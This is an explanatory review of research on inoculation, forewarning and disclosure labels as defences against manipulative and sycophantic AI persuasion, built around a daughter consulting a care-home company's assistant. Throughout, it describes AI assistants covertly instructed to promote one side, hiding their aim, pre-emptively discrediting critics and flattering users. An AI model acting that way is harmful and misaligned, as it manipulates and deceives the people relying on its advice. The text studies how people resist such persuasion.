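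Stafford cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as an independent demonstration that inoculation increases scepticism. But according to *From emergence to amplification*, that study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These may make people suspicious for reasons that don't apply to inoculation, so the study is weaker evidence against inoculation than it looks.

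The evidence suggests that inoculation slightly improves discernment and sometimes also makes people more suspicious. Sun and colleagues found a larger gain in discernment, 0.20 of d′, when researchers offered people money, and this did not make them more suspicious. Lack of effort may therefore explain some poor discernment, but it is unlikely to be the daughter's problem.

### True claims from the other side

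Headlines are a poor stand-in for the argument about the daughter's promise. A closer test would use true statements that support the side an inoculation warns against. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* includes such a test, in an exploratory analysis of an inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy. Participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some supporting delay. The inoculation made them slightly better at recognising false statements supporting delay, by 0.11 standard deviations, and did not noticeably change how they judged true ones. A defence should work this way, but the improvement is only about half the size of what researchers usually call a small effect.

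Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasive techniques without teaching them to distrust anyone who uses them. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and found that about 65% invoked some authority and about 65% appealed to emotion. A doctor giving honest advice may do both, so their briefing described 13 groups of techniques and included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

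In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults received this briefing, one of three other briefings, or none. Each then rated 20 claims about recent events, of which 13 were false and written by an AI. On a 7-point scale, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost nothing for familiar ones. All five groups believed the true claims almost equally, including a group that learned the techniques without the reminder.

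The reminder did matter when Guo and colleagues gave the same task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the techniques without the reminder, the model rated true claims lower but not false ones, so its discernment got worse. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. People may already understand that honest speakers use persuasion too, but stating it takes only one sentence. The result for unfamiliar topics is also encouraging for the daughter, who knows her mother well but probably knows little about how often people fall in care homes. But that result comes from single claims, not from a conversation in which an AI defends them.

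### Inoculating people against the truth

Inoculation can protect a mistaken belief even when it doesn't make people more suspicious in general. McGuire's, for example, protected the belief that people should get yearly chest X-rays. A political movement or a company can use the same method to keep people from learning that it has misled them.

The philosopher Endre Begby analysed a version of this tactic in a 2021 paper, *Evidential Preemption*. A speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it. The speaker adds that this evidence will be misleading, or that he has already taken it into account, so they need not change their minds when it arrives. Begby argues that this makes possible a kind of manipulation he calls epistemic grooming.

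Simple arithmetic shows why it works. Suppose a member of a movement thinks there is a 10% chance that its leader is stealing money. She also thinks that a newspaper is four times as likely to accuse him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the accusation appears, she should raise her estimate to about 31%. But suppose the leader has already convinced her that the newspaper accuses every leader it dislikes, guilty or not. She then thinks an accusation is equally likely either way, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She may even trust him more, because he predicted what the newspaper would do. Her reasoning is correct, but the error is in what he told her about the newspaper, which she may have no way of checking.

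The care-home assistant could also do this by telling the daughter that her brother will probably accuse her of breaking her promise, and that relatives often say such things out of guilt. When he objects, she will have a reason to dismiss him before considering whether he is right.

Well-meant inoculations can come close to using the same tactic. *Fighting fire with fire* proposes to protect people from conspiracy theories by giving them a "plausible meta-conspiracy theory", in which groups secretly work together to spread misinformation. This might reduce belief in particular conspiracy theories, partly by discrediting the people who promote them. It would also give people a ready-made reason to dismiss anyone they suspect of belonging to such a group, even if that person is telling the truth.

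Begby thinks evidential preemption is sometimes acceptable. Nobody has time to investigate every claim, and a doctor who warns a patient about a website selling fake cancer cures gives useful guidance. By the same reasoning, a method that can protect false beliefs may still be worth using to protect true ones, as long as people can tell good uses from bad.

One sign that inoculation is being used well is that the warning addresses the argument and not only the people who make it. If the warning states the argument about falls and then answers it, the daughter can check both, whereas a warning that care homes always lie gives her no argument to check. A blanket warning about AI assistants has the same weakness. Stating the opposing argument also gives true beliefs some advantage, because someone defending a false belief will often have to misstate it, and listeners may notice when they hear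 the argument in full. But the safeguard is imperfect, because McGuire's refutations made students doubt other arguments too.

A better safeguard would be to tell listeners what evidence should change their minds. The dementia charity's page could tell the daughter that a particular care home is worth considering if people as frail as her mother fall less often there than they do at home. She would then be harder to mislead with half the figures, but an assistant with a sound comparison could still persuade her. Training about tactics could similarly use examples from both sides, so that she also learns to notice a one-sided case for keeping her mother at home.

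### Questions without an answer key

All the measurements of discernment in this dispute use H and F, which can't be calculated until someone decides which items are manipulative and which are sound. A fact-checker can usually decide this for a headline about a flood, but there is no agreed list of sound arguments about what the daughter owes her mother.

The result can reverse depending on which arguments are classed as manipulative in the answer key. Suppose that after training she rejects 70% of the arguments for care homes and 30% of those against them. If the arguments for care homes are the manipulative ones, her d′ is 1.05. If they are the sound ones, her hit and false-alarm rates swap and her d′ is −1.05, which is worse than guessing. Her response bias is zero under either key.

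Researchers can test whether training makes people reject more arguments overall without deciding who is right, but they have to decide that to test whether people reject the right arguments. Even a rise in overall rejection is hard to interpret, because it would be an improvement if most of the arguments were bad.

Part of the difficulty disappears because moral decisions also depend on facts that can be checked, such as how often residents fall, what a home costs and what the mother said before she became ill. Researchers could test whether training helps people notice when an assistant misstates or omits these facts. Such tests would cover much of what a dishonest assistant is likely to do, but they would not settle whether the promise was about a place or about being looked after.

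Another reply is to score the form of an argument and ignore its conclusion. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as emotionally manipulative language. Researchers can test whether people recognise a technique without deciding whether the speaker's conclusion is true. For example, if a live-in carer is available and the assistant says that the only alternative to a care home is another night on the kitchen floor, it has offered a false choice, whether or not the care home is the right decision.

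Emotional language is harder to score. A description of the mother lying on the floor is distressing, but that distress is part of why the decision matters. Whether the description is manipulative depends on how likely she is to fall again and on the same moral question of how much her safety should count against her wish to stay at home. Guo and colleagues cite research in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when researchers also prompted people to think about accuracy.

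Researchers could also test whether people apply the same standards to both sides. They could write pairs of arguments with the same flaw, one for care homes and one against, and see whether training helps people spot the flaw in both. If training had only turned the daughter against care homes, she would spot the flaw more often in the arguments for them. Researchers would not need to decide where her mother should live to run this test, but a person could pass it by being equally careless about both sides.

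Based on Jones and Bergen's test of manipulation, researchers could ask people later whether they understand and endorse how they changed their minds. The answers need careful interpretation, because someone who has learned to distrust AI might disown a change that she made for good reasons. Asking about rejected arguments would help too. A month after the conversation, researchers could show the daughter the argument about her promise again, without saying where it came from, and ask whether she still thinks she was right to dismiss it.

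## How long protection lasts and how many people it can reach

A month after her training, the daughter may have forgotten most of it. A decision about care can take a long time, and she may consult the assistant many times before signing anything. In the older experiments that Banas and Rains pooled, protection lasted about two weeks before weakening. In newer experiments, it faded sooner.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans to track how protection declines over time. They inoculated people with a text, a game or a short video and tested them at delays of up to a month. About ten days after the first dose, some people also received a booster, which is a repeat inoculation, usually shorter, that renews the effect of the first.

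### A month of forgetting

The inoculation text dealt with a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. The experiment's 1,825 participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are the cause (the correct figure is 97%). Reading the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the inoculation. Among those who read the inoculation just before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

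Other participants read the petition 8 or 29 days after the inoculation. The table shows effect sizes (d) for the text, the game *Bad News* and the last of the three video experiments, compared with people who had no inoculation.

| Inoculation | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
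| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 30-second video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days, but only about a quarter of what remained over the next three weeks. Memories generally fade like this, quickly at first and then more slowly. Protection was strongest at the start, which, like the pooled results, counts against McGuire's idea that defences need time to build up. Banas and Rains may have missed the early loss because they had to compare different inoculations at different delays, whereas Maertens and colleagues followed a single text.

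Maertens and colleagues expected the text's effect to be gone by day 29. It was still statistically significant, but in a second analysis the data were only about twice as likely if some effect remained as if none did. The evidence for an effect was far stronger in the boosted group, but when the researchers compared the two inoculated groups directly, the booster's advantage was d = 0.19, which could be chance.

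Some of the text's effect may have come from the statement of the scientific consensus it included, rather than from inoculation. That would explain why people who read it gave higher estimates than before, when inoculation should only have kept their estimates from falling. Someone who remembers the consensus figure can repeat it a month later without being able to say what is wrong with the petition. The daughter has no such figure to remember about what she owes her mother.

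The game's effect faded faster. Its 674 participants rated how reliable misleading posts were, and nine days after playing, players differed from the control group by d = 0.24, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.50. Some players also got a booster, a new five-minute chapter in which they revised three manipulation techniques of their choice. At 29 days, players did not clearly differ from people who had never played, with or without the booster. But nearly half the participants had dropped out by then, leaving about 135 people in each group instead of the 220 the researchers wanted, so a small part of the effect may have survived undetected.

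The videos taught people to notice emotionally manipulative language, and participants then rated how manipulative various social media posts were. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version, so the test measured whether people could tell the two apart, not just whether they had become more suspicious. In the third experiment, with 2,219 people, a 30-second version of the video worked as well as the full version of almost two minutes. The fourth experiment followed 4,821 people for up to a month after they saw a short video. Maertens and colleagues conclude that without a booster, the video's effect was no longer significant within two weeks. But in the fifth experiment, with 2,220 people, those who had seen the inoculation video only once still did better than the control group at day 29 and had kept 78% of the original effect.

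### When the test is also a lesson

The most likely reason for this conflict is that everyone in the fifth experiment rated a set of posts right after the video, which let them practise what they had just learned. In the third experiment, people who were due to be tested later had no immediate test, so they did not get this practice.

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested people two days after they watched a video. Those who had also taken a test immediately after the video were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). Those who had watched the same video without the immediate test were almost no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment, which used a game, had much the same result and showed that the immediate test helped people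 remember the lesson.

Earlier experiments on *Bad News* fit this explanation. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021) reports that the game's effect lasted at least three months when researchers tested players at regular intervals. When they repeated the experiment without those tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

So any experiment that measures the same people repeatedly will tend to overstate how long inoculation lasts in ordinary life, where people aren't tested after seeing an advertisement. The dementia charity might also easily improve its page by ending it with a few sample claims from a care-home pitch and asking the daughter what each one leaves out.

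### Memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues propose that how long protection lasts depends mainly on how much of the lesson people remember. In their memory-motivation model, motivation matters mostly at the beginning, because people who want to resist manipulation pay more attention to the lesson and remember it better. McGuire thought instead that threat protects people by motivating them, in which case protection should fade as they stop caring about the threat.

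To test the model, the researchers quizzed participants on what the text, video or game had taught them, using 12 questions for the text and video and a similar quiz for the game. They also asked how motivated participants felt to resist misinformation. In the text and game experiments, people who had never been inoculated were just as motivated at day 29 as those who had, so motivation cannot explain why one group resisted better. Memory did differ between the groups, and boosters improved it without increasing motivation. Across the experiments, memory of the lesson was consistently the best predictor of how well people resisted misinformation.

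The fifth experiment tried to separate the two influences with different boosters. One video had emotional music and warned people about manipulation without explaining how it works. Another explained the techniques again without the music or the warning, and a third repeated the original video. At day 29, the effect was d = 0.26 with the warning, 0.44 with the explanation and 0.25 with the repetition, compared with 0.23 for people who had no booster.

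Two details complicate what looks like clear evidence for the role of memory. First, the warning video failed to make people more motivated, so the experiment could not show what extra motivation would have done. Second, repeating the original video improved scores on the memory quiz slightly more than the explanation did (d = 0.33 against 0.27), yet it added almost nothing to people's discernment. Similarly, the booster for *Bad News* improved players' memory of the game (d = 0.54) without measurably restoring its protection.

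Remembering the lesson therefore seems necessary but not enough. One quiz question asked which example the video had used, and a person can remember an example without being able to apply it to a new case. The researchers also did not control how much each person remembered. People who pay close attention tend to remember more and to judge posts more carefully, which makes memory look more important than it is. Even so, it is reasonable for the daughter's reminder to explain again how a one-sided case works, because a second warning that somebody wants to mislead her would probably do little.

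### From the laboratory to the advertisement break

Participants in these experiments were paid to watch, but a public campaign has to reach people who were about to do something else. To test this, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their inoculation videos, one on emotional language and one on false choices, as YouTube ads in the United States. The ads were aimed at adults who had recently watched political or news videos.

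Over 15 days, YouTube showed the advertisements to about 5.4 million people, and roughly 967,000 of them watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of these viewers one question each about which technique a headline used, such as one claiming that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or does nothing. It also asked similar users who had not seen the videos, and collected 22,632 answers from the two groups. Viewers recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often, just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would consider meaningful. But at about five cents a view, a campaign could repeat this effect for millions of people.

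van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a much larger gain on Instagram. Their 19-second advertisement reached 375,597 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. It warned them about emotional manipulation and gave a made-up headline as an example: "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, a poll showed people a different kind of advertisement, containing a headline and two possible answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. The researchers collected 403 answers from people who had watched at least half of the video, and 403 from a control group. Fearmongering was the correct answer, and 60% of the viewers chose it, compared with 38% of the control group.

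Five months later, the researchers polled the two groups again. This time 66% of 244 viewers answered correctly, compared with 44% of 432 people in the control group. The gap was 22 points, up from 21 in the earlier poll.

### Why five months is probably too good to be true

In the laboratory, the effect of a very similar lesson faded within two weeks, or within two days when no test followed it. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people remember a short message about one technique more easily. That may help, but the laboratory videos whose effects faded were also short and dealt only with emotional manipulation. Practice can't explain much of the difference either, because so few people answered the first poll that the second poll probably reached almost none of them.

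Selection is a better explanation. The researchers assigned people by month of birth, with those born in April, July or October as the control group. This would have worked much like random assignment if they had then polled everyone, but in the treatment group they polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached. The control group was not filtered in this way. People who stop scrolling to watch an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. They did answer the poll more often, 0.85% of the times Instagram showed it to them, compared with 0.34% for the control group.

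If selection produced most of the gap, we would expect it to stay the same for five months, because an advantage that people had before they saw the video would not fade afterwards. Such a stable gap is hard to reconcile with what researchers know about forgetting. The viewers were also about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more about inoculation, both at first and five months later. Van der Linden and colleagues treat this as a sign that the video changed behaviour, but more curious people would also click more often even if they had learned nothing from the video.

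The samples were also too small to rule out fading. With a few hundred answers in each group, the gap could have shrunk by as much as nine points between the two polls without the results looking any different. Both groups did somewhat better in the second poll, including the control group, which had seen no video. That could be chance, or the second poll may have attracted people who were better at this kind of question.

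Finally, the poll used one headline and offered two answers. Guessing would be right half the time, but the control group did worse than that. Most of its members chose "false dilemma", perhaps because they did not know what it meant. Viewers had recently seen a frightening headline presented as an example of manipulation, and that alone may have led them to the other answer. Both this poll and the YouTube one showed people only a manipulative headline, so neither could show whether people had also become more suspicious of honest ones.

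The video probably taught some people something, since there was also a gain in the YouTube campaign, which used more headlines and collected far more answers. But the 21-point gap applies only to people who watched. If the video had caused that whole gap and people who didn't watch had gained nothing, the average gain across all 375,597 people would have been about 2.6 points.

### Recognising a tactic and resisting it

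Both campaigns measured whether people could name a technique when asked. To resist a technique, a person also has to notice it without a prompt, decide that it is a reason to doubt the message, and then keep her belief or behaviour from changing.

Videos that teach people to recognise manipulation have less effect on what they trust and share. In laboratory experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five videos, each on a different manipulation technique, and asked people to judge manipulative and neutral posts. On average, the videos improved recognition of the technique by d = 0.50, but improved judgement of which posts were trustworthy by only 0.21 and the quality of sharing decisions by 0.17. Even these results came from direct questions that people answered just after watching a video.

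In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, an independent team (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) removed the questions and asked 3,832 participants in four randomised experiments to use an imitation social media feed as they normally would. Partway through, participants had to watch either the video on emotional language or an unrelated one. They then kept scrolling while the researchers recorded what they liked and shared and how long they looked at each post.

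With real tweets in the feed, the inoculation made no meaningful difference. This is fairly weak evidence against inoculation, because the tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, and sharing a moving, truthful post is not a failure to resist manipulation. The next experiment provides stronger evidence because it used posts that inoculation researchers had written as clear examples of several manipulation techniques. Inoculated people shared the emotionally manipulative ones as often as everyone else. They shared fewer of them (d = 0.16) only in the final experiment, where every post was either an example of emotional manipulation or its neutral counterpart. Seeing a feed like that may remind people of what they have just learned, but an ordinary feed or a conversation about falls, fees and promises contains no such reminder.

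Other evidence is more favourable. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, also used an imitation feed, showing real misinformation to 2,430 people in Britain. Inoculation reduced their engagement with it more than labels marking posts as false did. Skills from an inoculation can therefore carry over to behaviour, but researchers cannot assume they will.

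Nobody has yet settled whether this happens on a real platform. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran the video as an advertisement on Twitter and tracked what people posted. Their pool was 967,640 accounts that followed users who had shared misinformation. They found no meaningful change. In the first of their two studies, 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sources in both the inoculated and control groups. But Twitter's privacy rules and the usual limits of advertising meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted people could have seen the video. Even if it had made those viewers a tenth less likely to share unreliable links, the group's average would have fallen by less than 1%, which the study could easily have missed.

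Sharing doesn't matter in the daughter's case. When the assistant describes her mother lying on the kitchen floor, she might recognise at once that it is trying to frighten her, but sign the contract anyway because the picture stays with her. She might also resist the pitch without being able to name anything wrong with it. To test resistance, researchers would let the assistant make its case and then measure what she believes and does. Of the five experiments by Maertens and colleagues, only the one on the climate petition measured belief after an attack.

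### Boosters in a year

Nobody has tested a full year of boosters, but we can use the measured decay to estimate roughly how many boosters a year of continuous protection would require. The simplest estimate assumes that each booster restores the full original effect and that people then forget at the same rate as before. The number then depends on the kind of inoculation and how far the effect is allowed to fade before the next booster.

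| Inoculation and target | Days between doses | Boosters in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate text, effect never below d = 0.28 | 29 | 12 |
| Climate text, at least half the original effect | 8 | 45 |
| *Bad News*, effect never below d = 0.24 | 9 | 40 |
| Video with no test afterwards, some effect at all times | 2 or fewer | At least 182 |
| Climate text, if each booster doubles the time until the next | 8, rising to 128 | 5 |

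The last row doesn't assume that people always forget at the same rate. Repetition usually slows forgetting, and Maertens and colleagues expect that enough boosters would flatten the curve. Their first experiment offers weak evidence of this. Three weeks after the booster, the effect was 0.48, whereas the effect of a single dose would probably have fallen to about 0.3 in the same time. But the booster's advantage could be chance, and the doubling is only a guess, so five a year is optimistic.

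The most defensible estimate is that a text about a particular claim needs about one booster a month, and even then it has only a small effect for part of each month. Training about tactics would probably need more frequent boosters, although a short test after each video might reduce that to one a month. Twelve short videos with quizzes would take perhaps half an hour a year, which is little to ask of someone who wants the training. This schedule assumes, though, that people pay as much attention to the twelfth video as to the first.

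A public campaign could not count on people watching a booster every month. On Instagram, about one person in eight watched half of the advertisement. If a different eighth watched each month, chosen at random, the average person would see between one and two boosters a year instead of twelve. If the same people watched every time, they would be well protected and the other seven-eighths would get nothing. Buying more advertisements would raise the average in the first case, but it would do little to reach people who always scroll past, and they may be the ones who most need the lesson.

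People need continuous protection only when they can't predict when the persuasion will come. A false headline can turn up in a feed at any time, but the daughter chooses when to open the assistant. If she reads the charity's page just before each conversation, the lesson will be at full strength when she needs it, and forgetting it a week later will matter much less.

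## Warning people before they talk to a persuasive AI

A warning takes less time than any of these lessons and can appear every time someone opens an assistant. Forewarning means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Unlike inoculation, it includes no counterarguments to learn. The daughter learned from the dementia charity's page what a one-sided case leaves out. With a forewarning, she would learn only that a company has instructed its assistant to promote care homes, and she would have to decide how to respond.

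### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

The usual explanation of why a warning might help is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. People learn over the years how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they stop treating the message as neutral advice and ask why the speaker chose it. If a friend tells the daughter that many families wish they had moved a parent sooner, she will probably take it as information, but she may take it as a sales technique if it comes from someone she knows works for a care home.

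Warning people about a persuasive message doesn't always make them resist it, according to two meta-analyses in *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003). Psychologists had long assumed that it did, and often hid the purpose of persuasion experiments for that reason. A warning can threaten a person's attitude or self-image. When the topic mattered to people and had immediate consequences, or when the message actually arrived, they seemed to defend their attitudes by thinking of more support for them, and they resisted. When the topic mattered less, people who expected a persuasive message moved towards its position before hearing it. This can protect their self-image, because people who have already shifted a little need not see themselves as having been talked round.

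The care-home decision matters a great deal to the daughter, so she would probably react in the first way. She opened the assistant to examine her belief about her promise, and a warning might harden that belief instead.

### Two warnings that reduced persuasion

Wood and Quinn's evidence predates chatbots, which can answer the objections that a warning prompts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning about chatbots in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The AI then argued against each participant's position, or in a random direction if the participant started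 near the middle of the scale.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers measured the AI's effect on the average of four opinions and a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced that effect by 1.8 points. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the AI's effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. The reduction was 3.5 points in a third group, which was also told which side the AI would take. This extra information therefore made almost no detectable difference, though an experiment of this size could have missed a gain of two or three points.

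Pooling the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The evidence that warnings helped is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect, which is less certain than that range suggests. People in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average, so a 48% cut would be about four points, but pooling the results in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of only 2.1. On the other hand, some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and no warning would prevent that.

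Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested a far more detailed warning in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was supposedly contacting them for a campaign. It argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers chose because AI had been especially persuasive about them in earlier experiments. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. The third saw the same card with an intent disclosure, which named the policy and the method of persuasion, quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word, and revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

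Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 when the intent was disclosed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people who saw it could not recall it afterwards, and the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

People who saw the notice behaved much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They were more aware afterwards that the chatbot had tried to influence them (d = 0.49), and they reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. Of these people, 15.5% wrote a phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also wrote slightly more messages and were not measurably angrier. So a warning may undo some of the passivity that Tomaino found in people who think they are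 talking to an AI.

The intent disclosure combined several pieces of information, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that knowing the AI's position adds little. Learning that the AI had been told to hide its aim may have mattered more, because it gives people a reason to distrust the AI even if they like the policy.

### The label that the law requires

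Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who finished collecting their data two days earlier, tested a label based on the same idea, using the European Commission's own badge. Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but it had no measurable effect on persuasion. The results make an effect of more than about two points in either direction unlikely.

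The likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without the label, 98% of people also said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label. Even when people do not know, telling them may not help. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an AI weakened mistaken beliefs whether people thought their partner was a human or a machine. Tomaino's AI label even made people easier to persuade.

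The Article 50 label is a poor defence against persuasion, but it still has a purpose. People may want to know whether they are talking to a machine, whatever effect that has on their opinions, and the label could matter more in a social media feed, where the source of a post is less obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to identify their sponsors and, if personal data was used to target them, to explain how. Those rules do not cover chatbots. The daughter needs to know about the company's deal with the care homes, but Article 50 requires the company to make sure she knows its assistant is an AI, which she already knew when she opened it.

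A brief mention of the deal might not be enough either. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier shopping experiment in which an assistant promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that it was steering them, and adding the label "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. Shoppers can learn from the label that somebody has paid, but they still have to work out how the payment affects the advice.

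### A warning about flattery

Chatbots can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and take their side even when the users are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

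In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning could prevent this. In their preregistered experiment, 2,610 people each had an eight-turn conversation with an AI about a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about leaving somebody out. The researchers had told the AI to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner above the chat, while others saw one of three. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

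The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the AI, their rating of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. The plain AI banner had no measurable effect, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

| Warning | What the AI did | Effect on its influence | Effect on people's view of AI |
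|---|---|---|---|
| General warning that AI can be one-sided | Argued about politics | Cut by about half | No clear change in general trust |
| "AI-generated" label | Argued about politics | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Intent and instructions disclosed | Argued about politics | Cut by half | About 4 points colder towards the chatbot |
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Took the user's side in a dispute | No measurable change | No measurable change |
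| Warning about flattery, with or without its harms | Took the user's side in a dispute | No reliable change | Lower trust |

The contrast is less stark than it looks. People who saw the warnings about flattery rated themselves as slightly less in the right (d = 0.08 and 0.09). These differences could be due to chance, but the true effect could plausibly be as large as about 0.20. Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering AI, so we can't tell how much the flattery influenced them or what share of that influence the warnings removed. If flattery had raised people's sense of being right by d = 0.3, the warnings could have halved that effect and the experiment could have missed it. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the most detailed banner, because an improvement of more than d = 0.09 is unlikely.

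### Why the warnings differed

One explanation is that people can't dispute a compliment the way they can dispute an argument. Someone who knows that a chatbot praises everybody may still feel better when it praises her. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, none of the banners changed how much people felt that the AI understood, validated and cared for them. The researchers also cite work on flattery between humans in which compliments influenced people even when they recognised them as insincere.

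Flattery cannot be the whole explanation, though, because trust and influence can also change separately without it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading article written by an AI. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered people's trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, influence fell without a clear fall in trust. Asking people whether they trust an AI is evidently a poor way to find out whether a warning has protected them.

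Perhaps the topic matters, and people can stay detached when arguing about housing but not when discussing their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju, also from 2026, that counts against this. Warning labels did not reduce how overconfident a sycophantic AI made people when the subject was politics, which suggests that flattery is a greater obstacle to warnings than the topic is. But the evidence is not decisive, because confidence in one's political judgement is also partly a matter of self-image.

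The warnings also differed in how much new information they gave people. This explains well why the intent disclosure worked and the AI label did not, but it explains the sycophancy result less well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. However, Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general, and it worked. The banners about flattery also reduced trust, so they had some effect on what people thought.

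The best explanation may be that a warning encourages people to defend what they already think. This helps when an AI argues against them, as Orchinik and Rand's nearly always did. A flattering AI already agrees with the user, so she would have to argue against her own view to resist it. One result from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that a warning does more than this. Their disclosure increased counterarguing about as much among people who already supported the policy as among those who opposed it. But even the supporters had a list of claims to examine, which a user doesn't have when an AI tells her she did nothing wrong.

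The care-home assistant could use both methods. A warning should help the daughter question its figures on falls. The warning may help her much less if the assistant says she has done more for her mother than most daughters would, and that nobody could blame her for stopping now.

### What a perfectly rational person would do with a warning

Knowing about sycophancy would only partly protect even an ideal reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true and tells a chatbot which way she leans. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and passes one on. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one that never lies chooses whichever piece supports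 the user's view.

If she leans toward the wrong answer, an impartial chatbot will give her a fact that supports her mistake 40% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot can do so unless both facts support the right answer, which means it can do so 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

Even if she knows that the chatbot always flatters, she shouldn't ignore its fact completely, because the chatbot could find a supporting fact more often if she were right (1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time) than if she were wrong (64%). The fact is therefore 0.84 / 0.64 = 1.3 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, compared with 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times for a fact from an impartial chatbot. So she should discount what she hears but still become slightly more confident in her mistaken belief.

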